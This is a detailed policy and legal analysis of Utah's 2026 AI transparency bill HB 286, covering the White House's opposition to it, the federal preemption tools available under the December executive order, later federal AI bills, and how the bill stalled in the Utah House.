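The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs gave no reasons in its memo for opposing HB 286. But Utah legislators described concerns they had heard from the administration, White House officials spoke about state AI laws in general, and Utah critics raised their own objections. Most of the criticism concerned national security, the patchwork of state laws or state interference in AI development. Supporters of the bill answered that the White House had promised to leave child-safety laws alone.

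### National security

McKell did not explain the national security concerns that he attributed to the White House. Schultz told reporters that he could understand the administration's objections when states start "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", according to Cabrera.

Taken literally, that does not describe HB 286, which placed duties on AI developers and on Utah's own Office of AI Policy but none on any federal agency. The Utah Legislature's text of the substitute also contains several protections for national security or federal activity, most of them with gaps:

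| Subject | Protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published plans and summaries | A company may black out what it must to protect national security | The right does not extend to reports sent to the state |
| Federal activity | The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government | Theft of model weights is reportable whether or not it creates a catastrophic risk |
| Passing reports on | The office may consider national security before sending reports to legislators or other agencies | The office does not have to consider it |
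| Public access to reports | The state may classify reports as protected records | Conditions in the state's public-records law must be met |
| Annual report to legislators | The office must leave out anything that would compromise national security | None |

Those gaps are the best argument for the security concern. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would have had to tell Utah's Office of AI Policy within 15 days, even if federal investigators did not want the thieves to learn that the theft had been noticed. Each large frontier developer would also have sent the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models the developer was using internally. These summaries could indicate what unreleased models can do, for example in cyberattacks, so a foreign government would want to read them. The Department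 of Commerce would have handled the summaries, and the legislature's analysts expected it to spend only about $105,000 a year on the bill.

HB 286 could not have forced a company to break a valid federal law by giving Utah classified information, because federal law takes priority. But a company's assessment of its own commercial model is not normally classified. HB 286 would also have gone further than California's SB 53 on stolen model weights.

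No one in the administration is on record making this argument. It also does not explain why the White House called the whole bill unfixable, because legislators could have addressed it with short amendments. They could have extended companies' right to redact information to cover reports sent to the state, or required companies to report stolen weights to a federal agency instead.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank in Virginia, doubted that the concern was sincere. According to KUER, he told NPR that David Sacks had pushed harder than anyone to loosen export controls on Nvidia's AI chips to China. Toscano considered those exports a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill. That is a fair point about Sacks's consistency, but it is separate from whether a state office should hold such reports.

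McKell and Schultz may instead have heard a broader argument about economic and military competition. According to the Associated Press, the White House argues that a patchwork of state rules could hold back American companies competing with China. If that was the objection, the clauses on redaction and records would not have addressed it, because it applied to state regulation itself.

### The patchwork of state laws

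Sacks made the fullest case against separate state laws in a post on X on December 8, 2025, three days before Trump signed the December order. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media-watchdog site, he argued that developing an AI model in one state, training it in a second, running it in a third and delivering it over a national network is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets the federal government regulate. He expected 50 sets of often contradictory rules and cited laws on "algorithmic discrimination" in California, Colorado and Illinois. He also warned Republican states that their own laws against political bias would achieve little while California had the most market power.

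At the signing ceremony, Sacks said there were more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, with over 100 already passed, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. The next day he argued that the burden would fall hardest on small companies and startups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). A large company can hire lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules, but a company of ten people cannot. Compliance is even harder when two states' requirements conflict, because a developer can't easily train one model to satisfy both.

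HB 286 was a weak example of either problem. Most of its duties applied only to large frontier developers, so they would not have affected a startup. The bill did not require companies to get anyone's approval, although Trump complained at the same ceremony that they might need approvals from 50 different states. Its provisions on catastrophic risks also followed SB 53 so closely that a company could have reused much of the plan it had already written for California.

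Model Republic pointed out that Sacks had praised New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, for bringing her state's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, and argued that Fiefia deserved the same credit. But according to Axios, Sacks had also criticized SB 53 for adding to the patchwork of state laws. He could prefer no state law at all and still prefer that a second state copy California's law rather than pass a different one.

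Model Republic also wrote that HB 286 "explicitly paves the way for a federal AI framework", which overstates what the text would have done. The bill would have allowed, but not required, the Office of AI Policy to write rules for "alternate compliance procedures" once the federal government had equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. That clause covered only reporting, so safety plans, published risk summaries and whistleblower rules would have continued under state law unless Congress displaced them. Another clause made the bill's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a company could not have met Utah's requirements just by showing that it complied with California's.

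*Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that TechNet, a network of technology executives, testified in January that the bill went "well beyond" even California and New York by adding requirements and accelerating timelines. TechNet was right about the added requirements, chiefly the child protection plan. The complaint about timelines is harder to match to the bill's text, since Utah's usual reporting deadline was the same as California's and longer than New York's. TechNet's witness, Andrew Wood, may have meant the effective date of May 6, 2026, which was two months after the session ended, whereas New York gave companies until January 2027.

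The bill's similarity to SB 53 could also have counted against it in Washington. Axios observed that the Utah and California measures might together set a national standard in practice just as Congress prepared for another fight over preemption. A bill that copies an existing law adds little risk of contradictory rules, but an official who thinks states should not set the standard at all would see each copy as making the problem worse.

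By March the administration's general position was close to the second of these. It wanted states to back off AI laws in almost all cases until a federal framework passed, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Later that month, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said companies needed certainty that only Congress could provide, NPR reported. Of the objections made in public, this one best fits the word "unfixable", because HB 286 would still have been a state law whichever clauses Fiefia changed.

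Fiefia accepted part of this argument. He told Bloomberg Government that he supported a federal standard, "but my job is to protect my constituents" (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026). He and the White House disagreed mainly about what states should do while no federal law existed.

Cowley and Pignanelli (2026), a Deseret News column by two Utah political columnists, made a similar historical argument. Pignanelli wrote that Washington had moved quickly to oversee both the telegraph and the internet, in part to prevent a patchwork of state laws. But the main internet example, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, was a statute passed by Congress. Pignanelli recognized that the December order was not a statute and might fail in court, and he thought this gave Utah a reason to pass something that did not completely contradict the president.

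Cowley was more willing to drop the bill, calling it "not mission-critical this session" with so many other technology bills under consideration. The columnists disclosed that they represent organizations with interests in the issues they discussed. They also wrote that Trump asked Utah's leaders to abandon the bill because it was inconsistent with the December order. The memo, which came from one of his offices, does not mention the order and so does not support that explanation.

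### Whether the bill regulated AI development

Utah's Senate leaders distinguished between building AI and using it. Cullimore objected to HB 286 in January on the grounds that the state had always favored "a super light touch" on development, according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026). Senate President J. Stuart Adams, speaking about AI policy in general near the end of the session, said the state should regulate apps but leave research alone, according to Ginos (2026), in *Has the legislature done enough to regulate AI?*. Republican leaders feared that rules on development would encourage companies to move to countries with laxer laws, according to Cabrera.

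Fiefia denied that his bill crossed this line. He told the House committee that it contained "no content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms" and "doesn't touch development". He said he had already removed provisions that would have required an outside audit and created standards for safety protocols.

He was right about content, approval and algorithms. Under HB 286, no official could have told a company what data to use, how to train a model or how safe the model had to be. Each company would have set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

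The bill's rules cover how a company manages development, though they leave the design of the model to its engineers, so the claim that the bill "doesn't touch development" is too strong. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a company's "development" of a frontier model. It also requires a company to follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased models, its internal use of models and its risk assessments before a release. The Washington Examiner opinion article defended the bill with the narrower and more accurate claim that it "does not micromanage technical design choices."

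The bill's child-safety duties fit Adams's distinction better, since they applied to chatbots the public could use. But a company would have had to publish a summary of the risks before putting a new or substantially modified model into such a chatbot, so even these duties could have affected the timing of a release.

Some Utah critics argued that disclosure alone would slow development. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026), published the same day as the memo, describes a hypothetical company building a model to improve children's health and education. The company realizes that some users could misuse the model to harm children and reports the risk, as the law requires. Activists then attack the company, quoting the report. The company might reasonably slow or stop work to protect its reputation.

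The general worry is plausible, because companies do avoid publishing things that critics can use against them. But the example relies on a misreading of the bill. Under HB 286, a child safety risk comes from how a developer's own chatbot behaves toward a minor, not from someone else using the model against children. A company would have had to report on that kind of misuse only if it posed a catastrophic risk. The article's recommendation that legislators take more than a few weeks to study the issue is also milder than calling the bill unfixable.

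The Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Utah, opposed the bill outright. In a statement reposted on WritingPartners' *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) two days before the memo, the institute argued that the bill would force companies to publish their private judgments about risk or face million-dollar penalties. It also called terms such as "severe emotional distress" and "material modification" too vague. It argued that companies unsure of what the law required would delay updates or restrict what minors could do, and that teenagers might lose useful tools for learning and mental health.

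May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, another Utah think tank, had also told the House committee that the definitions lacked specificity, according to Deseret News. The complaint is partly right. HB 286 does not define "severe emotional distress", so a company could not be certain which chatbot conversations a court would put in that category. The bill also does not define a "substantially modified" model, which would have needed new risk summaries. But it required each company to explain in its plans how it decided when a change was large enough, which would have given the company some control over when new summaries were needed. Legislators could have added definitions, as the Washington Examiner article suggested.

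Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, objected to both of Fiefia's AI bills in an interview for the January article that KSL carried. He said they relied on "speculative fears" and the experience of a few unrepresentative users, and that controlling what information people could get from AI might violate the First Amendment. The First Amendment concern fits HB 438, which would have banned some kinds of chatbot content for minors, but HB 286 did not ban any content. A stronger free-speech objection to HB 286 would have been to its publication requirements, which the Libertas Institute had criticized.

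Sen. Daniel McCay, whom Fiefia was challenging in the Republican primary, told the Associated Press that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business." But companies would have had little reason to leave, because developers with enough computing power and revenue would have faced the same requirements whether or not they had an office or employees in Utah. McCay could still argue that the law would give Utah a reputation for regulation, but he offered no evidence that developers would stay away, and he had a political interest in criticizing his challenger's bill.

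### The promise to leave child safety to the states

In his December 8 post, Sacks acknowledged that states would still be able to regulate AI for child safety. Hendrix reported that he was more direct at the signing ceremony, where he said, "kids safety, we're going to protect, we're not pushing back on that". This promise was broader than the order's child-safety exception, which limited only what Sacks and another adviser could propose to Congress. The White House could therefore oppose a child-safety bill without violating the exception, but doing so would break Sacks's promise.

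A White House official later told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections. But Bloomberg Government reported in March that officials supported protections for children while arguing that the rules should ultimately come from the federal government. The two statements are compatible if the White House prefers federal rules but does not oppose state rules in the meantime.

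HB 286 was only partly a child-safety bill, so an opinion article in Deseret News (2026) oversimplified when it accused the White House of having "abruptly reneged" on a compromise with Republican states. One section dealt only with child protection plans and another only with plans for catastrophic risks. The rules on risk summaries, misleading statements, incident reports and whistleblowers applied to both. McCay also said that the bill went beyond child safety. Sacks had not promised to accept every bill that mentioned children.

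The NPR official's statement can also be literally true. Opposing one bill is different from telling a state that it cannot protect children, and the memo did not mention HB 438, which Schultz said the House would "for sure" move forward. But the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and made no exception for the part that Sacks's promise appeared to cover.

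Legislators could have separated the child protection provisions from the rest of the bill by removing the public safety plan, the reports on internal use and stolen weights, and the references to catastrophic risk in the shared sections. Large developers would still have had to publish child protection plans, summarize chatbot risks before a release and report incidents involving minors. The bill also had a severability clause, which would have kept the rest in force if a court struck down one part. Such clauses are routine, but this one is consistent with each half being able to work alone.

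A bill limited to child safety would have answered several of the objections. It would have removed most of the rules on internal development and the reports on which the best national security argument was based. It would also have met TechNet's complaint that combining child safety with "highly technical frontier model safety requirements" made parts of the bill unworkable. It would not have satisfied critics of public risk reports or vague definitions.

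Dropping the part of HB 286 that matched other states' laws also would not have made state laws more uniform, because Utah would have kept its most unusual requirement, the child protection plan. But Sacks had said he would accept state child-safety laws despite his concern about a patchwork. Removing the child-safety half instead would have made state laws more uniform, but it would have left a near-copy of SB 53, which his promise did not cover.

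Judging by the White House's public statements, keeping only the child-safety half was the most promising way to fix the bill. No public account of the talks mentions either side proposing this. Fiefia might have refused, since he wanted companies to explain how they would keep both children and the public safe. The Deseret News article that accused the White House of reneging also defended the catastrophic-risk half, noting that Sacks himself had acknowledged a "nonzero risk" of AI growing into a superintelligence beyond human control.

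## What legal power stood behind the opposition

The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs cited no law in its memo and had no obvious one to cite, because in February 2026 no federal statute set rules for frontier developers' safety plans. State AI laws stay enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress preempts them, according to *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a note on the December order by the law firm ZwillGen. The administration could not have cancelled HB 286, though it could have made the bill expensive for Utah.

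The Constitution also prevents the federal government from dictating how a state legislature votes. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The justices held that Congress may regulate people and businesses directly but may not order state legislators to pass a law or refrain from passing one. A White House office has no more power over state legislators than Congress does.

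The administration would answer that the memo ordered nobody to do anything. Federal officials are free to tell legislators what they think of a bill, and Utah would probably have lost a lawsuit over a statement of opposition. The memo's legal weight therefore depended on what the administration could have done if Utah ignored it.

### Lawsuits

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the attorney general 30 days to create the AI Litigation Task Force. The task force was to challenge state AI laws "inconsistent with" the policy in section 2, which is to extend American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework." A judge could not strike down a law just for being inconsistent with that policy, so the government's lawyers would need a separate legal ground. Trump suggested arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate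 commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and left the attorney general to find other grounds.

The task force could not have sued over HB 286 while it was still a bill. Federal courts decide disputes about laws that someone is enforcing or about to enforce, and an unpassed bill imposes no duties. If the legislature had passed HB 286 and the governor had signed it, the Justice Department could have sued before May 6, when the law was due to take effect, and asked a judge to suspend it during the case.

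The interstate commerce argument had some merit, because HB 286's definitions did not require a company or its users to be in Utah. But states often pass laws that affect how companies in other states do business. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of that pork came from other states. California's ban applied to sales inside California, so Utah's bill was more open to challenge. Legislators could have reduced the risk by requiring, as New York's law does, that a model have some connection with the state.

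The argument from existing federal regulations was weaker, because the administration was still asking Congress for a national standard. A free-speech challenge would have been more serious. In section 4 of the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that may compel AI developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment. Most of HB 286 consisted of duties to disclose or report, so this passage applies to it more directly than any other in the order.

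Courts usually allow states to make companies disclose plain facts about a product but are more suspicious when a state makes a company publish opinions. A company's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a weapon is partly opinion. The incident reports would have been easier to defend, since they mostly concerned events and would have gone to a state office instead of the public. An AI company would have been a more natural plaintiff than the federal government, because the company's own speech would have been at stake.

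The Justice Department can support a company's challenge to a state law without bringing a case itself. In August 2026 it filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's view, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota. xAI was challenging the state's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department filed the statement, but the litigation task force may not have written it. Still, the filing is a warning to states that see child protection as a safe subject, because a ban on such images protects children as well as adults.

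The Justice Department created a second AI task force in November 2026. It is easy to confuse with the task force in the December order, which exists to challenge state laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported that the second task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Its stated subject is AI misuse.

### The Commerce Department's list

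The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish its evaluation of "existing State AI laws," which could include HB 286 only if the bill passed. Even if it had passed on March 6, the last day of the session, the governor might still have been considering it on March 11. But the department could have named it later, and Utah's legislators had no assurance that it would not.

Listing a state law would have exposed the state to the order's other tools, chiefly a lawsuit and the loss of broadband money, but would not have made the law invalid. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a law firm's guide, describes a "sequenced process" in which Commerce first identifies laws and may then refer them to the task force. But the order also allows the task force to challenge unlisted laws, and section 3 does not require it to wait for a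 list.

Commerce missed its deadline. Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*, an undated law firm post written after March 11, said the department had not made any evaluation public. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026), a government-affairs firm's review, said it was still unclear about six months after the deadline how the department would apply the order to states with "onerous" AI laws.

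### Broadband money

The federal government could have hurt Utah most directly by withholding broadband money. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for high-speed internet. Section 5 of the order directed NTIA to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", the money left in each state's allocation after it pays for building networks.

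Utah's allocation was $317 million, according to a document from the Senate Commerce Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Five More State BEAD Approvals* (2025) reported that in December 2025 NTIA approved a state plan to spend about $207 million of it. The order put the remaining $110 million or so at risk, but not the $207 million, which was to connect about 30,000 locations. The $110 million is an upper estimate, because it assumes that Utah could otherwise have kept and used the whole remainder. It is nearly 500 times the $227,700 a year that the legislature's analysts expected HB 286 to cost.

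The condition was legally doubtful. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but said that Congress must state such conditions clearly and that they should relate to the money's purpose. When Congress created the broadband program in 2021, it did not make the money depend on state AI laws. Trump tried to connect the two by telling NTIA to explain how "fragmented" state AI rules threaten the new networks. *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*, a post on the telecommunications blog POTs and PANs, argues that if that reasoning is valid, NTIA could also withhold money over any other web application that uses a lot of broadband.

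Congress had also considered a similar condition in 2025 and dropped it. The Senate Commerce Committee's document used Utah to show how that year's moratorium would have worked. Utah would have had to certify its compliance even if it wanted none of the $500 million in new grants. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, which made it harder for an agency to argue that Congress had already meant the agency to have the same power.

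The administration could answer that a state is free to refuse federal money, and that the broadband program already affected state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that states had to agree not to enforce net neutrality or broadband affordability laws against participating internet providers. By about September 2026, 54 states and territories had signed their award agreements, according to Stateside. The comparison is imperfect because those laws governed the internet service the federal government was paying for, while HB 286 governed AI developers, which might have no part in the broadband projects.

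A funding condition can change what a state does even if its legality is doubtful. Broadband Breakfast reported that Blair Levin, a policy analyst at New Street Research, called the order "of dubious legality" but thought states might not challenge it, because they might prefer getting the money quickly over fighting a long lawsuit. The same worry surfaced in Virginia. A Utah legislator deciding on HB 286 would have had to weigh a small chance of a large loss against a bill that many colleagues already disliked.

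The threat was also vague during the 2026 session. In February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that states would get to keep and use their leftover money, according to Stateside. NTIA was due to say by March 11 which states were ineligible, but on March 6, the day Utah's session ended, the agency's head postponed the guidance to review comments and hear from state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In April, the Utah Broadband Center (2026) wrote that it had expected an announcement at a meeting in Washington the week after the session ended, but none came.

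In June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that the guidance would appear "this summer." Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that NTIA issued a notice on September 3, but that it covered only a new round of building and left other uses to "subsequent guidance." The next day, Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that further guidance was not coming soon. On September 30 states were still waiting, and six senators wrote to Lutnick and Roth to press for an answer, according to Keith (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. More than six months after the deadline, NTIA still had no published rule under which Utah could have lost its leftover money over HB 286.

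In December 2025 Republican Senators Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia tried to remove the threat by introducing a bill to guarantee states their leftover money. POTs and PANs described the bill as a way to negate the order.

Besides addressing broadband money, Section 5 also required every federal department to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A department could require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law, or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it received the grant. This part of the order applied most directly to a pending bill, because a state could lose eligibility by passing a law. Utah might have been able to pass HB 286 and keep a grant by promising not to enforce the law, but that would have defeated the purpose of passing it. Trump named no grant programs or amounts, and each department would have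 needed authority from the statute authorizing its grant.

### Rules from federal agencies

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had a more direct way to preempt HB 286. Within 90 days of the Commerce list, its chairman was to begin deciding whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid standard could have displaced much of HB 286 without a vote in Congress.

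The 90 days could not begin until Commerce published its list. The FCC can also regulate only what Congress has authorized, mainly communications by wire and radio, so a court might well have doubted its power over a developer's plan for preventing weapons misuse. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia asked the FCC in December 2025 not to preempt state AI rules. POTs and PANs notes that Utah was among them, so the state had formally opposed this kind of preemption two months before the memo.

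Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs." That instruction had little to do with HB 286, which set no rules for what a company's model should output. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal of July 2026 contained a related complaint about ideology in state AI laws and cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

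### What the child-safety exception covered

The child-safety exception, in section 8(b) of the order, bars the two advisers from proposing that Congress preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. It also covers state laws on data centers and on state governments' own use of AI. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce list, grants and agency rules contain no similar exception.

Under the order's text, the task force could still sue over a state child-safety law, Commerce could call the law onerous, and NTIA could then withhold money. The words "otherwise lawful" narrow the exception further by excluding child-safety laws that violate the First Amendment. Lawyers have sometimes described the exception more generously. ZwillGen's summary, for example, is too broad in saying that child safety protections are "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts".

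Officials could choose not to use those tools against child-safety laws. Trump wrote in section 1 of the order that a national framework should ensure "that children are protected," and Sacks had promised publicly that they would leave such laws alone. But Utah could not have gone to court to enforce that political promise, or even the exception as written, because under section 9 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the federal government.

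The exception applied only to the advisers' proposal to Congress. It would have covered HB 286's child protection plans, chatbot risk summaries and reports of child safety incidents, but not its provisions on catastrophic risk.

### Federal proposals after the memo

Congress, unlike the president, could have overridden a state law such as HB 286. Three proposals from 2026 show how a federal statute might have treated the bill if Utah had passed it, although none was law when the White House wrote its memo.

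The framework for Congress that the White House issued in March was, like the memo, not legally binding. A federal statute that respected the limit in section 8(b) of the order would have left HB 286's child-safety provisions in place. The catastrophic-risk provisions would have been vulnerable, since the order called for Congress to displace any state law that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

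#### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Large frontier developers would have to write and follow plans for managing risks before they release new models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to a federal center for AI standards.

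The freeze would apply to new and existing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would probably have covered HB 286's public safety plan, which had to address unreleased models, their security and their internal use. The child protection plan is harder to classify because it concerned chatbots already in public use but also imposed duties on the companies that develop the models. Utah would have argued that this plan regulated a product, while an AI company would have argued that it regulated development.

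State legislators warned that technology companies would exploit that kind of uncertainty in court, using the freeze's wording against state laws it was never meant to cover. On June 16, 203 of them from 42 states asked Congress to reject the freeze, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator from Ohio. Fiefia was one of seven signers from Utah.

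They also objected that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework." That objection is fair for state laws on subjects such as copyright and discrimination, but too strong for those on catastrophic risk, where the draft contained duties much like those in HB 286. In *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, Broadband Breakfast described the combination of disclosure, outside audits and a shorter freeze as an attempt to make preemption politically workable, but judged that the draft still faced "daunting odds." Its sponsors had not formally introduced the discussion draft when DLA Piper published *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* in June 2026.

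#### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which drops the general freeze on development laws. Section 9(b) would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, all concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. The ban has no end date. Section 9(c)(3) would let states keep laws and requirements "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms from AI use.

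Applied to HB 286, those two provisions would have split the bill roughly in half:

| Part of HB 286 | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Preempted | It discloses how a developer manages catastrophic risk |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Preempted | They disclose risk assessments to the public or the state |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Preempted | Section 9 covers incident reports and names stolen model weights |
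| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Probably preempted | It is a disclosure rule aimed at developers, though Utah could still use its general laws against deception |
| Child protection plan and chatbot risk summaries | Kept | Exception for minors |
| Reports of child safety incidents | Kept | Exception for minors |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably kept | It protects employees and is not one of the three areas |

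A company might have argued that none of HB 286 qualified for the exception because the bill as a whole did not relate "specifically" to minors. Utah would have had the better argument, because the exception also covers individual "requirements", and the bill's severability clause would have let a court keep the child-safety sections even if it struck down the rest.

The word "new" in section 9(b) is also unclear. On its own, it might exempt existing state laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which had both been signed by then. If Utah had enacted HB 286, the clause's sponsors would presumably have wanted it to cover that law too.

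Large frontier developers would still face duties like those in HB 286 under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering much the same subjects as Utah's public safety plan, and report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official for AI security. As in HB 286, unauthorized access to model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The federal bill is stricter in several respects. It would require an annual independent audit, which Fiefia had removed from his own bill, and allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day that a violation continued. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that HB 286 did not give to any official.

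Utah would have kept a role in enforcement, because state attorneys general could choose to receive reports under the federal law and sue companies for penalties. Sending incident reports to a federal official would have answered part of the security objection to Utah's Office of AI Policy, although reports could still have reached any state whose attorney general signed up.

The division leaves one gap. The federal duties apply only to developers above a threshold of computing power, but section 9(b) protects developers of AI models of any size. A state could not require safety plans from a company just below the threshold, even though the federal law would not require them either.

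H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

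## The legislative record and whether the pressure stopped the bill

The House stopped work on HB 286 on February 5, 2026, a week before the date on the White House memo. The memo therefore can't be why the bill first stalled, though it may have kept the bill from moving again.

### The bill's path through the House

HB 286 had its first reading on January 20 and went to the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee on January 26. The committee heard it the next day. Eight members, including Fiefia, voted to recommend the substitute, none voted against and two were absent, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). The absent members, Colin Jack and Verona Mauga, had both voted at the start of the meeting, and Jack was back for the next bill, so their absence is weak evidence of opposition.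 Seven members of the public spoke for the bill, while Kennedy of the Abundance Institute and Wood of TechNet spoke against it.

The committee vote made the bill look more likely to pass than it was. Rep. Paul Cutler, the committee's vice chair, said some definitions needed clarity, and Rep. Leah Hansen said families also had a responsibility to keep their children safe, according to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies*. Both still voted yes, since committee members can recommend a bill while expecting changes later.

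The bill reached the floor on February 5. Fiefia told the House that a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He said the company had rushed the chatbot out two weeks early to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to circle the bill, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, which reported no reason for the motion. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a private legislative tracker's page on the bill, lists no vote count for the motion, so members probably approved it by voice.

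Legislators routinely circle bills. The Senate, for example, circled HB 438 on March 4 and took it up again the next day. Snider's motion to circle HB 286 therefore didn't kill it, but only Fiefia could move to uncircle it, and he needed a majority. The list of actions has no entry for uncircling, so either he never made the motion or it failed.

HB 286 stayed on the calendar for 26 days. On March 2 Schultz told Deseret News (2026) that it would probably not get a floor vote, and on March 3 the House returned it to the Rules Committee. From March 4, the start of the session's last three days, supporters would have needed two-thirds of the members present to remove it from the committee. On March 6 the House struck the enacting clause and filed the bill with the others that had not passed. The House did the same that day to HB 438, which the Senate had already voted down, so this was a routine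 end-of-session procedure.

| Date in 2026 | HB 286 | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | First reading in the House | Session begins |
| January 22 | | Deseret News reports Cullimore's doubts |
| January 27 | Committee recommends it, 8 to 0 | |
| February 5 | House debates and circles it | |
| February 12 | | Date on the memo; House committee recommends HB 438 |
| February 15 | | Axios reports the memo |
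| February 20 | | House passes HB 438 and HB 276 |
| March 2 | | Schultz says a floor vote is unlikely |
| March 3 | House returns it to the Rules Committee | |
| March 5 | | Senate defeats HB 438; HB 276 clears the legislature |
| March 6 | House strikes the enacting clause | Session ends |

### Errors about the date and the chamber

The delay to HB 286 had already begun when the White House sent its memo, but several news reports put the memo before the hold, which makes it look like the obvious cause. Utah Public Radio wrote that the White House had sent the memo "just days earlier" than Snider's motion. PYMNTS wrote that the letter "had its intended effect" and cited the hold on the House floor as evidence. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* said the bill hit a wall "in the final days of the session", but it had stopped a month earlier.

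HB 286 never left the House, as PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) reported. The other common error is to say that it died in the Senate. People may have confused it with HB 438, which had the same sponsor and failed in the Senate, or assumed that a memo reportedly sent to a senator concerned a bill in the Senate.

The bill's status confused other outlets too. LegiList's *HB 286* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the bill as having passed the House. KSL originally reported that the bill had passed, then corrected its article. Axios' *What we're watching on the last day of the legislative session* (2026) still listed HB 438 as moving through the legislature a day after the Senate had rejected it.

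### The memo and the private talks

HB 286 had already been on hold for a week by the time of the White House memo, around February 12, which suggests that the memo did not stop the bill.

The memo could still have kept the bill on hold. Fiefia failed to bring it back and leaders turned against it more openly, as one would expect if the memo had that effect. Deseret News wrote on March 3 that legislative leaders had "backed away" from HB 286 after it became the clearest example of the White House targeting state AI policy. But events would have looked much the same if House leaders had decided against the bill by February 5 and never changed their minds. The week between the hold and the memo is too short to tell whether they meant the hold to be permanent.

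On February 12, the White House evidently thought the bill could still pass, since officials otherwise had little reason to write a memo against it. If they sent the memo to the Senate majority leader, as Axios reported, they may have been preparing for the House to pass the bill.

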